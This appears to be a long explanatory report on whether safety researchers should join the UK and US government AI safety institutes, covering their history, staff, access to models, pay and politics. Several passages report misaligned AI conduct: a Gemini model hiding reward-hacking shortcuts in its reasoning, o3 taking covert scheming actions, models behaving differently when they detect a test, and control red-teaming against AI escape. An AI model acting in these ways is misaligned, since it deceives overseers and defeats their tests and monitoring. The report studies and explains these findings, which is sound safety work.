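# Whether safety-minded researchers should join government AI safety institutes

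## The two institutes and three researchers who joined them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and study ways to make them safer. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023, and both have since changed their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (the UK institute). The American one has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US centre). They test the models of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People in the field call these companies "labs" and the most capable models of the day "frontier models".

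The institutes need staff who understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge already work at labs or could easily get a job at one. A few well-known safety researchers chose government anyway, including Geoffrey Irving, who moved from Google DeepMind to the UK institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that people often ask about the move, often because they are considering something similar themselves.

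### How the institutes began

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that was barely five months old when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley in November 2023. According to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), a progress report by the institute's chair, the summit led nine leading AI companies to agree to let governments test their next models before and after release. It also led ministers to turn the Taskforce into the new institute, with a larger mission and a longer-term footing. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

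President Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to set up the US centre. The centre was meant partly to help the department carry out the duties in Biden's executive order on AI, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST was already known for measurement science and technical standards, including those for cybersecurity. In early 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the centre. In November 2026 the centre's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre was still part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials said its officials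 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

Both institutes began by depending on the labs' consent, without powers comparable to those of the American car safety regulator, which crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets standards for manufacturers. In a 2024 profile of Irving for *TIME*, Billy Perrigo described the labs' promises of early access for the UK institute as voluntary and non-binding. He added that a future government could turn the institute into something more like a regulator, able to compel labs to share models and follow its recommendations. The US centre also started from voluntary agreements, which the labs made under Biden. ABC News reported that the new safety pact President Trump sought with the leading companies in September 2026 was also voluntary.

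### What technical staff do there

The UK institute's first big project was pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Hogarth set out four areas for them to test:

- **Misuse.** Does a model make it easier for someone to cause serious harm, above all with chemical or biological weapons or through cyberattacks?
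- **Societal impacts.** How does contact with AI systems affect people, and what do people use the systems for at work and in private?
- **Autonomy.** Can a model that acts semi-independently copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI?
- **Safeguards.** How well do a model's protections hold up when someone tries to get round them?

Such tests can go only as deep as the tester's access allows. A tester may only be able to send a model questions and study its answers. White-box access also lets the tester look at the model's internal workings.

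Some of the work is closer to research than to testing. Soon after Irving arrived, the UK institute formed a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute later split the team into several, because the right method depends on how far off a danger is. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* explains the difference. Labs already have defences against people who want a model's help with biological weapons, and they agree on the details of the threat, so the institute's staff can try to break those defences. No lab had defences against an AI system escaping human control when the institute began to study that danger, so staff ran games in which one team simulated the defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitoring systems of this kind.

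A senior researcher also spends a good deal of time advising colleagues and officials. At first, Irving spent about 80% of his time on safety cases and 20% on broader questions, from the statistics of testing to the likely course of AI development. By the end, he spent 20% on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and divided the other 80% among most of the institute's research teams. One of his favourite parts of the job was the meetings where machine-learning specialists, civil servants, lawyers and policy experts worked out how the government should deal with AI.

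The American job was narrower, at least in its official description. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes Paul Christiano's role as designing and running tests of frontier models, with a focus on capabilities that matter for national security. He was also to contribute guidance on conducting such tests and putting protections in place.

### The choice of employer

The main employers for researchers who want to make AI safer are labs, governments and independent organisations, which are usually nonprofits or universities. A lab's safety team studies and reduces the risks of the company's own models. Two of the nonprofits are part of Christiano's career: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, and METR, which tests frontier models as a third party.

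People who compare these jobs often consider counterfactual impact, meaning the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened if someone else had taken the job, or no one had. By this measure, a less prominent post that would otherwise have stayed empty can score higher than an important one that an equally good candidate would have filled. They also consider career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more useful in later jobs. People can move from a government post to other work. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-release testing at the UK institute, went on to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

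Short stays were common at the UK institute from the beginning. David Krueger, an academic who helped set it up, returned to university work and advocacy after six months. The Taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury's appointment as a research director in October 2023. By February 2024, she and the institute had agreed to collaborate in other ways, partly so that she could focus on her other projects.

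Irving, Christiano and Jade Leung, the institute's former chief technology officer, stayed longer and became the standard examples of researchers moving into government. All three had worked at OpenAI before joining government. By December 2026 all three had left their full-time government posts, and none had returned to a full-time job on a lab safety team.

### Geoffrey Irving

By early 2024, Irving had spent eight years in machine learning, nearly all of it at companies that a safety researcher might now leave to join an institute. At Google Brain he co-led a team that built neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI he led a team working on the safety of highly capable AI and the alignment of language models, and at Google DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team. He is best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors. Two systems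 argue against each other and a human judges. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023, when the Taskforce was first hiring, a potential recruit doubted it would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving".

He left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the institute. He spent part of the next few months on family travel and a mathematical side project, then started work in April 2024. He told Perrigo that progress on alignment had been too slow, so he would work on coordination instead. He later became the institute's chief scientist.

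In May 2026 Irving announced that he would leave. In *Reflections on AISI* he gave family as his reason and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He had mixed feelings about going, called the institute his favourite job to date, and urged experienced research directors to take over his post. He said he would stay on as an adviser. 80,000 Hours has since introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

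### Jade Leung

Leung's background was in AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how AI develops. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she left her job as governance lead at OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer of the new UK institute. She moved in October, making her one of the earliest senior recruits from a lab.

In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, replacing Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. She divided her time between Downing Street and the institute and reported directly to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, and to the science secretary. The new role went well beyond safety. According to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she was to support the government's plans for economic growth by helping Britain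 benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. When she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up the institute, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK.

She left both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and continues to give strategic advice on AI safety and security in both positions. (This taskforce is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became the institute.) She also took up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University.

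### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He then founded ARC and launched the testing project that became METR. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named him head of AI safety at the US centre. He gave up a seat on an oversight body at Anthropic when he joined, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

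Before the appointment was official, staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it, according to VentureBeat. They objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, a view that gives priority to the long-term future. They feared that these ties could compromise the centre's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism argue more generally that its concern with a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation. One source also alleged that the hire had been rushed and kept quiet until that day, and Raimondo herself reportedly ordered it.

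The evidence for a staff revolt is weak. It comes from at least two anonymous sources who, according to VentureBeat, had "direct knowledge of the situation". The article does not identify them as NIST employees or say how many people had threatened to leave, and readers soon pointed out that only one or two unhappy staff members might be involved. Raimondo, Christiano and the centre's director had not replied to VentureBeat's requests for comment when it published the article.

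Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the one expert it quoted by name, considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work that Biden's order required, such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and thought a fast hire was worth celebrating. But he also understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive, since they were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement and the new centre had to test for hypothetical risks. Kaushik said the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, should reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best scientists, but she went ahead with it.

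It is less clear how Christiano's government work ended, or whether it has. In August 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back at the nonprofit as executive director. He would still spend some time advising governments and AI developers, and might do more of that again later.

Christiano's stated reason was a research bet. He saw a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. If they did, people would have little time to find another approach, so ARC is trying to prepare one in advance. Its researchers want to explain, step by step, how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use the explanation to predict how the model will act in new situations, and use those predictions to train it better. Christiano gave ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.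 He still thought very few other options could compete with it, because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

On 9 September 2026, Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he asked readers not to take the move as an endorsement of its safety practices.

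Accounts conflict about his government position that autumn. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* uses the past tense, saying he "served" as a senior adviser at the US centre. Financial News reported that he had left the centre but still advised a government safety office under the Commerce Department, which may be a muddled description of the same post. The OpenAI Foundation used the present tense, describing him as a senior adviser at the centre. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has a page titled *Paul Christiano* with a first-person biography that also lists the advisory role in the present tense, alongside his job at ARC.

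The Foundation's version is the most credible because it includes a condition that would be pointless if Christiano had already left. As a government adviser, he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Most likely, he had stopped being head of AI safety by August 2026, on a date that none of these accounts gives, and was still a government adviser in September. The introduction to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, also fits this, since it puts only the headship in the past. The recusal changes what the government gets from him, because his main task in the job he took in 2024 was designing and running model evaluations.

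## Model access and influence compared with a lab safety team

Lab safety researchers work with models their employer already has, while researchers at an institute depend on companies to provide models and on other people to act on the results. These are the usual reasons for choosing a lab, but the events of 2026 only partly support them.

### How a model reaches government testers

Government testing starts with a voluntary agreement. In the US, Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign one with the centre, in 2024. NIST said then that the centre would receive major new models before and after release, and would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The centre added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI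 had also changed.

The company gives the institute's testers a version of the model, often shortly before launch. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, the saved version about to be released, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). After the tests, the institute can share its findings and advise the company, but it cannot overrule the company's staff, who decide what to fix and whether to delay the release.

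Government institutes publish their findings last, if at all. The UK institute published its results on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, but Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that much of the institute's activity happens behind the scenes. The US centre has stopped publishing.

Outside testers also make more progress on some risks than on others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none on testing whether people could lose control of the model. This fits Irving's experience that outsiders can test defences most directly when everyone agrees on the threat.

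### What lab staff can see

Some problems, such as one Google reported in October 2026, are very hard to find in a finished model. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad behaviour, such as taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning.

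Training with the penalty made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A government tester who saw only the model's answers could not have noticed this. One who could also read the raw reasoning might have caught the model taking shortcuts without mentioning them. But the tester would have needed an earlier version of the model to learn that it now mentioned them less often, and a record of which penalties Google had applied to which text to learn why. Google's staff had the training records and could change the penalty.

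Outsiders can get part of this material without joining a lab. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the exercise lasted only one month, and all four companies had agreed to it.

### The access dispute of September 2026

During 2026 the US government became more involved in deciding who could use American frontier models, and when. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who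 gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August officials met technology leaders to finalise a security review of "closed" models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) described the review's enforcement as unclear.

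In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

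The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic appeared to have complied. It is less clear what OpenAI did, because the company declined to comment.

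On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, which left American companies free to give the institute early access again. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic about the report but got no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction appears to be over, but the Telegraph's story does not establish that either company has since given the institute an unreleased model.

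Even a short interruption matters when the job is to test models before launch. A decision in Washington could have made the institute miss the test even if its staff had the right skills, a willing company and plenty of money. Safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI did not need an agreement between two governments to study their employers' models.

### How much safety research needs a lab

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed most of the research he wanted to do fitted better inside a lab, where he could work at a larger scale and with deeper access to frontier models. By 2026 he called this view "a bad take" and attributed it partly to having worked in labs for so long.

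Irving still thinks that some research is easiest inside a lab, such as work that needs full white-box access to the most capable models or full-scale reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a company rewards a model for good results. He now thinks he was wrong to treat this part of the field as the important one. Lab researchers naturally choose projects that use their special advantages, and they also share tastes and some groupthink. Irving says that labs therefore try a fairly narrow set of strategies, which may not be enough, whereas independent organisations can try others.

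Irving now believes that the institute's work is sometimes valuable because the institute is part of the government, and sometimes simply because it employs talented people outside the labs. He was about to start an independent alignment nonprofit when he wrote this, so he had a reason to favor independent research. But he was also one of the few people who had led research teams both at a lab and at the institute.

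On his argument, the choice depends on the project. Researchers at an institute will struggle to compare different rewards across many large training runs, but they can do much of the work of writing safety cases or attacking a lab's defences if the lab cooperates.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Since autumn 2026 researchers have also been able to get deep access by working for an independent evaluator that places its staff inside a lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give such a team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

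Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October, from METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six people, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

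METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, which can remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so. Outsiders therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot check it.

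OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

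The time limits are also tight. Six people from Apollo have four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them, or to control their successors. They will look for this during training, in tests and while OpenAI's staff use the models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets the team explain publicly what it could and could not examine. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

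In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and acted voluntarily, but he concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise.

Apollo makes a good technical case for embedding evaluators in AI companies. A dangerous model could cause harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators can't check those procedures by questioning the model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published it, but the Google case supports the argument.

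Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges wrote before METR's team had begun its work at Anthropic, and METR's frank account of the redactions counts in its favour. The objection that access can be revoked still holds, and it also applies to the institutes' voluntary agreements.

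For a researcher who mainly wants to see how a lab trains and uses its models, a place on METR's team at Anthropic is probably better than a job at either institute. But that team has only six people, and they have no power to change the models they study.

### From technical advice to government decisions

Irving gives two examples of the institute's technical work contributing to policy. In his first few days there, he helped to word the Seoul commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies made around a summit in May 2024, and made sure the technical details were right. He does not say what he changed, and another specialist might have made the same corrections. Still, a new arrival was able to work on a text meant for many companies, including competitors of the lab he had left.

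His other example is the institute's tests of Mythos. He says people across the British government, other governments and the wider field took up the results, but he does not name a decision that followed from them. The model was also alarming even without the institute's tests. Anthropic had withheld it from public release over cybersecurity concerns, and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, was already using it.

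The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* names Mythos as the trigger for the White House's plan to review new models before release. It also mentions growing public concern and the departure of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) likewise attributes the administration's change in position to Mythos. The institute's tests may have helped officials understand the danger, but there is little basis for crediting them with the American policy. The policy's effects on the institute were also mixed. Within months of the growing American interest in reviewing models, the institute faced the request to keep them from British testers.

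### The letter to Burnham

The clearest case of access to a senior decision-maker is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. In it, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on the growing risks. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and thought it had come much closer in recent months.

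Burnham quoted the directors' main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also warned that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

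The institute had its own test results, but some of the most striking numbers came from the labs. A summary on a German-language blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), includes OpenAI's estimate that each of its researchers now directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR used internal data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before. The institute presented this evidence to the prime minister but could not have produced most of it alone.

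The letter probably supported a position that Burnham had already taken. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. On 30 November he had a full set of proposals ready, including a new Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Officials are unlikely to have prepared all this in a day. The Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services. Other leaders were moving in the same direction. By 28 September, Brakel (2026) was already responding, in *We must pressure AI companies*, to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models.

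The institute's staff also had a chance to shape Burnham's view before the directors put theirs in the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) traces his warning to his conversations with the institute and the heads of labs "over recent days". Burnham also asked for the letter to be published, which made the directors' uncertain technical judgement a public part of his case for action.

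Little of what followed binds the labs. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at a summit in November 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. He may struggle to win US support because Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

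The announcement included one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham described nothing in the bill that would require a lab to submit a model for testing or slow down its research.

### What lab safety staff can change directly

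Lab researchers can sometimes act on a finding without persuading a government first. In 2025 OpenAI developed training to stop its models from scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. When Apollo's staff stress-tested the trained models, the rate of covert actions by o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The real improvement may have been smaller than measured, because models sometimes realise that they are being tested, and Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this affects their behaviour. OpenAI's researchers could change the training, while Apollo's could measure the result and look for flaws.

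Outside reviewers can have a more modest effect by influencing what a company says about its risks. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on the dangers of models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines discussed in an updated review. Those revisions were to the report, and Anthropic would still have decided whether to change the model.

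Lab safety staff need their managers' agreement to change how the company trains its models, and a change at OpenAI does not bind Google or Anthropic. A researcher at the UK institute can raise a problem with several labs and with ministers, but needs the labs' cooperation to get it fixed.

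## Pay, hiring and political durability

Researchers can only have this kind of influence if they can get a government job, afford to take it, and stay in it. The UK institute looks fairly secure on all three counts for someone who has lived in Britain for several years. The US centre has been much less stable, and since 2025 its staff have faced threats to their jobs, their remit and their right to publish.

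### What the UK institute pays

The institute (UK AISI) pays staff a base salary plus a technical allowance. Most offers come to between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job advert that closed in July 2026. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, to each employee's pension. Its adverts for research posts give the same salary range and pension rate.

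| Level | Salary | Base part of salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

A researcher who joins at the bottom of Level 5 earns £105,000, of which £43,380 is an allowance. The institute also contributes £17,851 to the researcher's pension, which brings the package to £122,851. It calculates that contribution on the salary without the allowance. At the same rate on the whole salary, it would contribute £30,419. The difference matters most at the top, where moving from Level 6 to Level 7 raises the allowance but not the pension contribution.

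The institute calls the sum of base and allowance "take-home salary", but that figure is before income tax. In the civil service's main scheme, the pension contribution funds a retirement income rather than adding to cash pay. That income depends on earnings and length of service, so someone who stays two years builds up only a small one.

The allowance makes the institute's pay far more competitive than ordinary civil service pay. Without it, the Level 5 researcher would earn £61,620. But a lab can also offer shares, which its advertised salary usually leaves out. The shares may become worth more than the salary, or they may lose their value or be hard to sell. The fairest comparison is between the institute's £122,851 and the lab's salary plus pension, with a separate, cautious estimate for the shares.

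American federal jobs normally come with a pension, help with health insurance and employer payments into a savings plan, so the salary understates the total package, as it does in Britain. They don't come with shares, though, and the shares a researcher gives up by leaving a fast-growing lab could easily matter more than these benefits.

### Who can get a job there

The security engineering post requires Security Check clearance, a form of government vetting, which the institute sponsors for candidates who don't already hold it. Candidates should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Foreign nationals may be eligible for some jobs.

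Other posts have stricter rules. UK AISI considers only British citizens, including dual nationals, for two senior engineering jobs on its chemical and biological team. Candidates may also need Developed Vetting, a deeper check that typically requires about ten years' UK residence. A British researcher who has spent a career in San Francisco could struggle to meet the residence requirement.

The institute asks for a shorter commitment. The security advertisement sets no minimum stay, although the new engineer would spend at least the first year on platform and product security. The team that studies how AI influences people has advertised a six-month contract, full-time or part-time, for someone early in a research career. The Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests and monitoring still work as models become harder to read, was open to people at a range of experience levels and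 expects them to come in three days a week.

Former lab employees may also have to declare or sell their shares. British civil servants must declare any holdings that could benefit from their official work, and their department can tell them to sell. That would clearly cover someone who tests Anthropic's models and owns Anthropic shares. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. Researchers can sometimes step aside from the affected work, as Christiano agreed to do when he joined OpenAI's board. But a model tester who has to avoid one of the biggest labs is much less useful, so candidates should settle this before they resign.

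Federal employers also generally hire US citizens, which rules out many of the people who work at American labs.

### Losing the job

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. Later that month the administration targeted the centre in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). These are mostly recent hires, who have less protection against dismissal. Many of the centre's specialists were probably on probation, since it was only fifteen months old.

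The director's job was even less secure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then known as CAISI. He left within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

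These accounts disagree about whether Burns had started the job, but not necessarily about why he lost it, because the department gave no reason. The Post's explanation fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A poor background check is also easier to believe than a sudden preference for another candidate, though it is strange that the White House would only then discover Burns's employer, since his LinkedIn profile showed he had been at Anthropic since December 2024.

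This is the most discouraging episode in the centre's history for researchers at labs. Burns's experience at a frontier lab made him a strong candidate, but it also seems to be why he lost the post. An ordinary researcher would attract less attention than a director, though. NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign over Christiano's hiring, yet he was probably still advising the centre months after Burns had gone.

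Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He resigned as director after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. In November ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that other staff had left.

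The UK institute has had an easier time. It has survived under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, and under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, both Labour. Only the change from Sunak to Starmer brought a different party to power, and no prime minister has been hostile to the institute, so it has not faced a test like Trump's return was for the US centre. It also has a much larger budget, around $80 million a year compared with the US centre's $10 million. The £500 million in Burnham's Budget could add to that, although it also has to cover other work.

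Irving and Leung, two of the institute's most senior people, left in 2026, but both did so for personal reasons and kept a role there.

Researchers who move to a lab still risk a sudden reorganisation. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

### Losing the mandate

The government can change the purpose of a researcher's job without changing their position or salary. This is an obvious worry because both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names.

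Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the change would sharpen its focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and crime, and that it would not work on freedom of speech. This was a loss for researchers interested in bias or online speech.

Most of the original research programme survived. The institute's 2026 adverts include posts on chemical and biological misuse, AI's influence over people, and the control of systems that may be working against their users. These match the areas Hogarth set out two years earlier. The Control Red Team attacks the defences that labs build against their own models, and few, if any, government jobs are closer to the traditional concerns of AI safety. In its review of 2025, UK AISI also reported a new partnership with Google DeepMind on alignment, with shared data and joint publications.

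The institute's standing abroad has also grown, and a government that uses it to build alliances has a reason to keep it going. After the institute tested Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from its work. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Kendall planned to cooperate with countries such as France, Germany and Canada.

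The American institute's change of name in June 2025, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a sharper political message. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Axios had expected the centre to turn from safety towards speeding up AI, but it carried on testing models.

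We can learn less about the centre from the second American renaming, in 2026, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and the new term spread across the government. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office changed its name too.

A researcher can learn more about the centre from its official duties than from its name. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Staff are also supposed to compare American models with those of rivals, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The page doesn't mention the risk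 of people losing control of AI.

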